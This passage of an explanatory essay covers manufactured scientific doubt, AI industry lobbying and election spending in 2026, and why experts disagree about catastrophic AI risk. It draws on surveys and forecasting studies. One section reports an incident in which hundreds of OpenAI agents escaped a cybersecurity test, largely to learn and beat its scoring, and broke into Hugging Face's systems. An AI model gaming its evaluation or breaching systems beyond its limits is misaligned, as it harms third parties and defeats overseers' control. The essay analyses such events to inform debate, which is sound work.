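A propagandist with money can also run trials and publish only the convenient ones. Making each trial as small as possible yields the most misleading results for the money. With enough money for 1,000 patients, a propagandist could run 1,000 one-patient trials and publish only the 450 or so failures, whereas a single trial of 1,000 patients would almost certainly favour B. But sharing other people's results is often the better tactic. In the example, a propagandist would have to run about 20 trials, as many as all the scientists together, to produce five misleading ones, and readers might discount industry research.

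Companies can also influence what a field publishes without any researcher having to change their views, by funding scientists whose usual methods already give convenient answers. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner call this industrial selection. For example, industry funded studies that measured whether a class of heart drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, and these found that the drugs did. Later studies that counted deaths showed that the drugs increased them.

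A journalist with no stake in the matter can have a similar effect by giving both sides equal coverage. When the model's policymakers heard one result from each side in every round, they learned the truth more slowly than when they heard two results chosen at random. With the figures above, the balanced pair carries only about a quarter as much net evidence for B as the random pair. This harm differs from the false balance in Koehler's experiments, where readers misjudged a count of experts they could see. The model's policymakers reason correctly from each result, but their sample is unrepresentative.

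The policymakers in the model never ask why someone sent them a result, so a suspicious official would be harder to fool. Weatherall and colleagues also accept that a model cannot prove what happened with tobacco. The model applies to catastrophic AI risk only by analogy, because nobody can run repeated trials of whether advanced AI will escape human control. On that question, a company would have to select among experts' opinions rather than trial results, and eminent people in the field already take both sides.

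### Scepticism about superintelligence as a political tool

In 2018 Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked whether the tobacco strategy might spread to the debate over superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which has some other aim, such as avoiding regulation, though a single statement can serve both aims.

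Baum saw hints of three political motives for scepticism about superintelligence. Some academics wanted to protect their field, which had lost funding in the 1970s and 1980s after grand predictions failed, and feared that talk of superintelligence would bring another collapse. Some public intellectuals seemed to be defending a broader story about human progress. Corporate leaders such as Mark Zuckerberg had an interest in presenting software as harmless, though Baum treated this as conjecture. He thought most of the existing scepticism was honest. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* summarises his finding that people used this scepticism politically far less than they used scepticism about climate change.

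He nevertheless thought a campaign to spread doubt could work unusually well. Outside scientists studied tobacco, whereas the people who know most about AI often build it, and their employers would bear the cost of restrictions. There were already many sincere sceptics, so a company would not need to create any. The uncertainty would also be hard to resolve because the technology did not exist. Some of the companies also ran the search engines and social networks where people get their news.

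In 2018 the sceptics ran no advertising campaigns or other expensive operations. Technology investors and executives now fund a large political operation against restrictive AI rules, but it differs from the one Baum imagined. Tobacco companies publicly denied a danger that their own research had confirmed, whereas the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic say publicly that advanced AI could be dangerous, and the political dispute is largely about what the law should require. Baum also foresaw that a company might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, as polluters do when they advertise their care for nature.

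### Lobbying and election spending

American AI companies have sharply increased their lobbying. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used in AI, spent $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and about $6 million in 2025, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that in the first half of 2026 OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, while Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million. Meta spent the most of any large technology company in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

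Much more money went into the 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the group $25 million, and that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave $50 million. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave personally. A rival network, Public First, supports stricter regulation. Its nonprofit arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

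| Spender | Purpose | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Federal lobbying, July–September 2026 | $5.9 million | Gold |
| Nvidia | Federal lobbying, July–September 2026 | $2.15 million | Infobae |
| Anthropic | Federal lobbying, July–September 2026 | $2.11 million | Infobae |
| OpenAI | Federal lobbying, July–September 2026 | $1.53 million | Infobae |
| Leading the Future | 2026 elections, against restrictive rules | At least $54 million | Syndicated post-election report |
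| Public First | 2026 elections, for stricter rules | Over $63 million, by its own count | Syndicated post-election report |

The election totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The lobbying figures are only roughly comparable, because Nvidia used a different accounting method from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Both sides of the dispute over AI regulation spent millions of dollars on elections, although the head of a group that campaigns for AI safeguards told reporters after the third-quarter filings that all the money was on the side of no regulation. In the most expensive contest, a New York primary, Public First, which supports safeguards, spent $15 million backing Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Its rival, Leading the Future, spent about $8 million, and Bores lost. Across the country, Leading the Future's candidates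 won 41 of 48 races and Public First's won 10 of 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats, so these results are weak evidence of what the money achieved.

Voters also probably learned little about AI from the spending. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online advertising campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. One committee in the Leading the Future network praised a Democrat in Utah for opposing Donald Trump's movement, while another praised a Republican in Texas as a warrior for that movement. Public First's committees also varied their message with the audience. Advertisements that do not mention AI may help to elect sympathetic legislators, but they cannot change how much agreement voters see among AI researchers.

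Neither network is fully transparent. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, an arrangement that a watchdog says broke disclosure rules. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) notes that Anthropic required that its gift to the other network, Public First, not go towards elections. A restricted gift can still free other donors' money for campaigning. Public First's own figure for the elections exceeds the roughly $40 million that its nonprofit had raised from donors other than Anthropic by September. Later gifts, direct donations to its super PACs or advertising about issues rather than candidates could explain the gap, but the nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot easily check.

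These records show that people with a financial interest spent heavily to influence legislators. They are not evidence that anyone paid researchers to doubt catastrophic risk or to believe in it. A company that wants to stop a bill may not need to manufacture doubt, because the bill must pass so many stages that a few friendly legislators may be enough to block it.

### The charge that warnings serve the companies

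Critics of Anthropic accuse it of manufacturing alarm. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser, said in May 2025 that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries, but that the company exaggerated them far beyond the evidence. That October he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that supports him. Regulatory capture is when an industry or its leading companies shape the rules for their own benefit. In August 2026 Sacks attacked a plan for the government to test new models before release, which the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, supported. He predicted that companies would queue for approval as Americans queue for driving licences.

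Critics charge that AI companies can benefit from warning about their own products. A warning that a product could threaten humanity can make it seem powerful enough to be worth buying, and can also lead to rules that hurt rivals. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, argues that Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, would gain from suspicion of openly released ones. Compulsory tests would also burden smaller rivals more than they would burden Anthropic.

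Critics also see organisation behind the warnings. Wilcox points out that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, helps fund a centre that places journalists who cover AI in major newsrooms. In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic with a public warning of catastrophe that drew more than 170 million views. Le Recul's *Anthropic veut ralentir l'IA* (2026) reports that a public relations agency was placing his interviews the next day, although he had said he had worked with nobody. Four days after Coxon left, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and for an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate. Such an exemption could help companies agree on safety measures, but it could also help them avoid competing.

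The timing also counts against the charge. A company about to sell shares usually avoids suggesting that its main product should develop more slowly. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* noted that the call might reduce the valuation or postpone the sale, and that Amodei's supporters cited his long history of similar warnings. The sale went ahead and set a record at about $1.5 trillion, according to Wilcox, which shows that a company can warn of catastrophe and still attract investors. The figure was lower than the one under discussion in September, but too many things affect a share price to tell how much the warning reduced it.

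According to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, Sacks also told CBS that it made no sense to run an advanced AI company while believing that advanced AI would end humanity. A person might do so because they believe others would build the technology less carefully. But that belief is also convenient for anyone who wants to build it, so citing it does not prove that someone is sincere.

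Some criticism of Anthropic comes from people who also worry about AI catastrophe, such as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz examined a leaked bill that the company had drafted. He judged it stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. A single federal law would be convenient for a company that operates nationally. But Public First, which Anthropic funds, spent millions to elect a candidate who had written a state law regulating large developers. Anthropic's political record therefore does not fit the claim that it favours only rules that hurt others.

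### When unanimous experts are less persuasive

Each accusation encourages voters to suspect that a group of experts shares an interest. In the preliminary paper *When consensus hurts*, De Moragas (2020) uses a mathematical model to show how this suspicion can make unanimous advice less convincing than divided advice.

Three experts tell voters whether to pass a reform or keep the status quo, and the two options are equally likely to be right. An unbiased expert picks the right one 85% of the time. Voters think there is a 50% chance that the decision affects the experts' own interests, in which case all three will defend the status quo whatever the evidence.

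If two experts favour the status quo and one favours reform, voters can conclude that all three are unbiased, since biased experts would never support reform. Two opposing opinions cancel out, and the remaining one makes the status quo 85% likely to be right. If all three favour the status quo, voters cannot tell whether they are honest or biased. The chance of hearing such unanimous advice is:

if the status quo is right: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.85³ ≈ 0.807

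if reform is right: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15³ ≈ 0.502

The probability that the status quo is right is therefore 0.807/(0.807 + 0.502), or about 62%. The third endorsement has reduced it from 85%.

A much weaker suspicion of a shared interest is enough to make unanimity less persuasive than a two-to-one majority. With these experts, this happens once voters put the chance of a shared interest above about 11%. For experts who are right 95% of the time, the threshold is below 5%, because such experts rarely disagree and a two-to-one majority among them is already very convincing.

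An interested party can weaken a consensus without finding a dissenter by claiming that the experts share a bias. A company could say that safety researchers depend on donors who fear AI, and a campaigner could say that sceptical researchers depend on technology companies. Biased experts could respond by having one of their number pretend to disagree, as they sometimes do in De Moragas's model. This possibility makes a dissenting panel member weaker evidence that the panel is honest.

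Some evidence from outside the model supports the effect. In a survey by the economists Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales, 55% of Americans believed that stock prices are hard to predict, but only 42% did after hearing that all the economists on a panel agreed with that view. The climate experiments mostly found the opposite, so the effect probably depends on how strongly people suspect the experts involved. Agreement between people whose interests conflict would arouse less suspicion, which is also why Miller wanted a consensus to include socially diverse members.

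### Telling manufactured dissent from honest dissent

Three questions help identify a manufactured dispute: who pays for it, who started it, and whether the people involved change their views when the evidence changes. These questions are more useful for judging a campaign than for judging an individual, because a company can build a misleading campaign entirely from sincere experts by choosing which of them the public hears.

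Funders with a stake in the outcome support both sides of the political fight over AI. Researchers' opinions, however, are hard to predict from who pays them. Yann LeCun worked for Meta for more than a decade, and Geoffrey Hinton worked for Google until 2023, yet they hold opposite views on catastrophic risk. Baum found that most of the sceptics he discussed had no apparent ties to industry. Moskovitz's funding of journalism is a reason to check the coverage for bias, but it does not show that any journalist changed a story.

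People disagreed about AI for sincere reasons long before the present lobbying began. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that would design ever better machines and leave human intelligence far behind, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published an attack on the ambitions of AI research. Coxon's use of a public relations agency is evidence about who spread his warning, and it is a reason to trust him less if he denied having help. But it doesn't show that Anthropic arranged his resignation, which embarrassed the company.

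The strongest evidence against the tobacco companies was internal records showing a gap between what they knew and what they said. No comparable records about catastrophic risk have become public from an AI company, so outsiders have to compare statements with events. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's automated agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Amodei cited such incidents, and AI's growing ability to help build its successors, when he called for a slower pace. Sacks, who had earlier said there was no evidence for the level of concern, said in September that the reaction was becoming a panic. This doesn't prove bad faith, because an attack on a company's computers is weak evidence about human extinction, and a reasonable sceptic might revise a low estimate only slightly. Both men would be easier to assess if they had said beforehand what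 would change their minds.

A warning is also more credible when the company gives something up to act on it. OpenAI says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September "at serious competitive cost", and Anthropic says it delayed the first stage of training its new models by six weeks, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. OpenAI's pause followed a series of security failures, whereas Anthropic said no incident had prompted its delay. Outsiders have only the companies' word for how much these decisions set them back, and OpenAI might have paused out of ordinary caution.

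Proof of a selfish motive does not settle whether a claim is true. The tobacco industry's research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, a scientist who studied asbestos, because another cause of lung cancer would draw attention away from cigarettes. Hueper's research was sound, and asbestos does cause lung cancer.

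## Why AI experts disagree

Financial interests are a poor guide to what individual AI researchers think about catastrophic risk, so their disagreement needs another explanation. Researchers may have different information, expect technology to develop differently, or want different outcomes. They also come from several fields that have never agreed on whose judgement counts. If they disagree only because they lack information, more evidence should lead them to agree, but disagreement from the other causes may persist however much evidence there is.

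### Four questions

Journalists often describe two camps, but AI researchers divide over at least four questions, and people who agree on one often disagree on another.

One disagreement is over whether transformative AI, meaning AI that would profoundly change society, is near. Early in 2025 Dario Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, meaning a rapid acceleration in which AI systems design better AI systems, judging by the title of a November 2026 update cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) accepts that some systems can now test and adopt changes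 to themselves, but argues that this does not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI's effects to be modest over ten years and refuses to forecast further ahead, according to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025).

Researchers also disagree about whether advanced AI could escape human control. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Yoshua Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes both, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues in a 2025 book with Nate Soares that superhuman AI built with present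 methods would kill everyone. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses a 2024 interview in which Yann LeCun gave the opposite view. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks countermeasures will keep up, as they have with earlier technologies. For example, he expects people's AI assistants to block manipulative messages much as spam filters block junk mail.

A dispute about priorities became prominent in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Some researchers who study bias, surveillance and the treatment of workers objected that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from harms that AI companies were already causing. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres have since argued that the pursuit of human-level AI rests on a political ideology more than on science. A respondent to a 2025 survey thought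 the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Researchers who worry more about loss of control reply that fixing present harms will achieve little if nobody can control later systems.

Experts also disagree on a separate question, whether regulation would help. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Jeffrey Ladish says he left Anthropic because AI development needs real government oversight. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate their need to coordinate and could simply stop. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions that rest on estimates of extinction risk.

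These camps overlap a good deal. Amodei is building AI that he expects to become very powerful soon and considers dangerous. David Sacks called loss of control a legitimate worry in 2025 but opposes a government test before release. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that the supposed split between "ethics" and "alignment" researchers hides much common ground. Both groups don't trust companies to regulate themselves, worry about competitive pressure and support many of the same policies.

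### What surveys find

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated how much they agreed with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

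Many respondents did not fit neatly into either cluster. About 77% (78% in the abstract) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to study it. Respondents therefore agreed much more about what researchers should do than about how large the risk is.

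Field's sample is small and may be unrepresentative. People already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Every average he reports for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them.

AI Impacts, a research group, has run a much larger survey four times since 2016. For the latest round, it invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and analysed 1,580 responses. It collected the responses in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. A minority gave very high figures,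 which raised the mean to 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 49% of respondents put the chance below 10%, 25% put it between 10% and 25%, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

The same survey shows how much answers depend on wording. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, compared with 2059 in the 2022 survey. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The 56-year gap between the two answers suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

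The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has polled a panel of experts and forecasters about AI since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most of its superforecasters qualified by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a government-sponsored geopolitical forecasting tournament. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030, with AI compressing years of research into days or weeks, and 28% to slow progress, with AI remaining a useful assistant, which leaves about half for something in between. These figures need some caution because one commenter argued that the announcement misreported the answers. In late spring 2026 the institute asked the panel about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a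 Bloomberg article, calls these polls the best attempt it knows of. It concludes that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the odds are worryingly high.

Similar figures can describe very different dangers. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years unless safeguards improve. They appear to be the participants in Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. That study defined catastrophic harm as killing more than a million people or costing more than $100 billion. A large cyberattack could cost that much without killing anyone, so this 10% is not comparable with Hinton's.

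Researchers' views on policy vary just as much between surveys. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, found that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted international bodies to manage the risks, while only about 15% wanted technology companies to. The researchers were also less keen than American voters to slow AI down. However, only 120 of the 8,000 researchers invited took part. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. Opinion may have changed between the two surveys, but they also reached different people.

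### Whether better information would help

Field suspects that many sceptics do not know the arguments for concern. In his survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gain resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that humans can always switch AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

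The link between knowledge and concern was weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people already worried about AI have more reason to read about it.

Field also tried to change opinions directly by randomly giving each participant one of four short texts, three warning about technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but by too little to distinguish from chance. Participants read for less than five minutes, and only 87 got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

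The Forecasting Research Institute made a much longer attempt in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The concerned group were specialists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and revised their forecasts of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

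| Median answer | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
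| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The study later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI after GPT-4's release, so even the small change in estimates did not come entirely from the discussions.

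Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments cannot explain why they changed their views so little. It may still explain some of the scepticism among the many machine-learning researchers who have never read them. The 22 participants may also have been unusually hard to persuade, because the institute chose people who already disagreed strongly.

People in other fields also keep their views after working with opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated, often because each theory held under different conditions. Even a partial resolution like this requires an experiment that both sides can run, and no such experiment exists for human extinction.

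### How much evidence it would take

The participants looked for shared test questions, which the institute calls cruxes. A good one would have an answer by 2030 and would change both sides' estimates of the risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would affect their views. The concerned participants would worry less if years passed without one.

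Even so, the answer would on average reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of how little a fairly informative question can change a sceptic's mind. Suppose the sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and thinks a warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. If it appears, the estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it does not, the estimate falls to 0.41%. The two outcomes average out to the original figure:

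0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

The possible changes to an estimate, weighted by their probability, must average out to zero, because someone who expected the answer to raise their estimate on average should already have raised it. Even after the warning sign, this sceptic's estimate is still far below the concerned group's starting estimate of 25%.

Evidence can also push people further apart even when both sides interpret it in the same way. The two groups' final estimates were 20% and 0.12%. Suppose an event then occurs that is five times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it will not. Bayes' rule multiplies both groups' odds by five, which raises the concerned group's estimate to about 56% and the sceptics' to 0.6%. The gap grows from 20 percentage points to 55, although neither group has made a mistake. To reach 20%, the sceptics would need evidence about 200 times as likely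 if the danger is real as if it is not. Four independent events of this kind would be enough, but incidents involving similar models from the same few companies are rarely independent.

The two sides also wanted different evidence. The questions that the concerned participants would find most informative were mostly about progress in making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The sceptics' questions were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Research that answered one group's questions might therefore not change the other group's views. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether people on their own side changed their minds. The institute thinks they would probably take such a change as a sign of surprising new information. But if many people are waiting for respected colleagues to change their minds first, a whole group could be slow to respond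 to evidence that each member would accept alone.

### Whether 2026 moved the sceptics

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for. According to SMARTmania, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to beat it. Breaking out of a test resembles the dangerous abilities in the shared question, but it is not the same as self-copying or avoiding shutdown. A concerned researcher can point out that hundreds of agents worked together outside their limits without the testers' knowledge. A sceptic can reply that the agents were trying to do well in a badly secured test and had no plans beyond it.

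Most of the people who publicly expressed greater worry were already worried. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, who has long worked on AI safety, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Insider.gr notes that people who predict disaster had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, until the summer's events brought their fears into public view.

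The sceptics' recent statements show less movement. Sacks described the reaction in September as a panic. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* appeared after OpenAI released a collection of new mathematical results in October, but still found no proof of runaway progress. Two examples cannot represent all sceptics, and Sacks is an investor, not a researcher. News coverage may also hide changes of mind in either direction, because reporters looking for warnings quote people who give them. All five experts in the International Business Times article warn of disaster.

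Surveys cannot yet fill this gap, because no published study appears to have asked the same sceptics for their estimates before and after July 2026. AI Impacts found that the median estimate of extreme risk doubled between 2023 and the end of 2024, more than a year before the incidents. The survey that Sandle reports came after them, but it shows what researchers want done, and someone can favour a slowdown because of cyberattacks or job losses while thinking extinction very unlikely. The institute could run such a study cheaply by going back to the 22 people in its collaboration.

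### Different expectations of technological change

Experts may interpret the same event differently because they start from different pictures of how technology develops. Fisher and Severini make this argument about whether AI will transform society. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect it to, with "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. They say the two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stagnate. Fisher and Severini think science cannot prove any answer to these questions.

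The long quarrel between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis shows how hard it can be to tell these pictures apart. Kurzweil thinks technological progress as a whole grows exponentially, because a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits. Modis thinks growth follows an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. Early on, the two look almost the same. Compare a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year with one that grows in nearly the same way but can never exceed 1,000:

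exponential: 2ᵗ

S-curve: 2ᵗ / (1 + 2ᵗ/1000)

After five years the first curve has reached 32 and the second 31, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. After fifteen years they have reached 32,768 and 970. Someone with only the first five years of data has to choose between the curves on other grounds, such as whether they know of a limit to growth.

Both methods have produced bad forecasts. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extended a trend that he had begun with coal production and predicted that progress would become almost infinitely fast by 2025. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to stop growing at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it has since passed 90%. These failures also count against part of Fisher and Severini's argument. Forecasts with dates can turn out to be wrong, so evidence can test the disagreement about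 speed, though slowly.

Whether genuine intelligence requires biology matters less for the risk of losing control of AI. An AI agent that breaks into a company's systems does the same damage whether or not a philosopher would call it genuinely intelligent.

The adversarial collaboration gives this explanation some support. The two groups gave almost the same chance of AI outperforming humans in most economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everybody would be hard even for an AI. The concerned participants started from cases in which a more intelligent species, such as humans, drove others to extinction. They also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more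 than the sceptics did.

Temperament may influence which starting point a person finds natural. Hinton has said that optimists and pessimists differ in mood, and that his own worry comes from being "mildly depressed".

### Whether they want different things

The AI debate provides a test of Sarewitz's idea that arguments about facts stand in for a dispute about values. Koçak and colleagues compared guests' arguments on Lex Fridman's interview podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They used several language models to break each argument into premises, which might be current facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims, or judgements about what is desirable. They then used the models to look for the premises underlying the disagreement in each optimist-pessimist pair.

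On existential risk, claims about causes made up 40.1% of the roots of disagreement, forecasts 25.7%, current facts 19.0% and value judgements 11.1%. Because some kinds of premise were more common than others, Koçak and colleagues compared each share with how often guests used that kind. Forecasts caused more than twice as much disagreement as expected from their frequency, while facts caused about half as much and values about two-thirds as much. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that permanently controlling superintelligence is impossible, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

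This counts against the idea that experts disagree about risk because they hold different values, although the method has limits. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and what they say in an interview may differ from what convinced them. The models also had to infer the 42.5% of value judgements that guests left unstated. But the method could detect disputes about values, since it found proportionally far more of them in discussions of AI companions, where guests disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine could count as a good one.

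Values matter more in the dispute about present harms. Bristow and colleagues describe many alignment researchers as broadly utilitarian, trying to protect as many people as possible, including future generations. Ethics researchers more often prioritize people who already bear the heaviest burdens. Two people who agreed on every probability could therefore still want to spend a research budget differently. The two groups also disagree about facts. The ethics camp generally considers uncontrollable AI a negligible danger for the foreseeable future, and anyone who believed that would give it a low priority, whatever their values.

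### Who counts as an expert

A patient with heart disease knows roughly which doctors to ask, but there is no similarly obvious set of experts on transformative AI, because nobody has built it yet and several groups can each claim relevant knowledge.

Machine-learning researchers know how current models work, but a third of Field's respondents had either never heard of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests, or knew only its name. Yampolskiy compares machine-learning researchers to software developers, who are not necessarily experts in cybersecurity. Safety researchers know the arguments about catastrophe better, but many chose safety work because they were already worried, and those in Field's survey were slightly less familiar with some machine-learning concepts. Superforecasters have a measured record, but mostly on political questions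 that were settled within a few months or years. Fisher and Severini would add philosophers and historians of technology, who have thought more about long-term change but have often dismissed the subject.

Company staff can see models before the public does, but their employers have a stake in the debate. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews in 2026 with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Irving put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented.

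Estimates of AI risk vary widely depending on which group is surveyed. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave 10% for a broader set of outcomes with no deadline. The different questions explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. Officials can therefore choose convenient experts, as Sarewitz described, citing forecasters if they want reassurance or safety researchers if they want support for strict rules.

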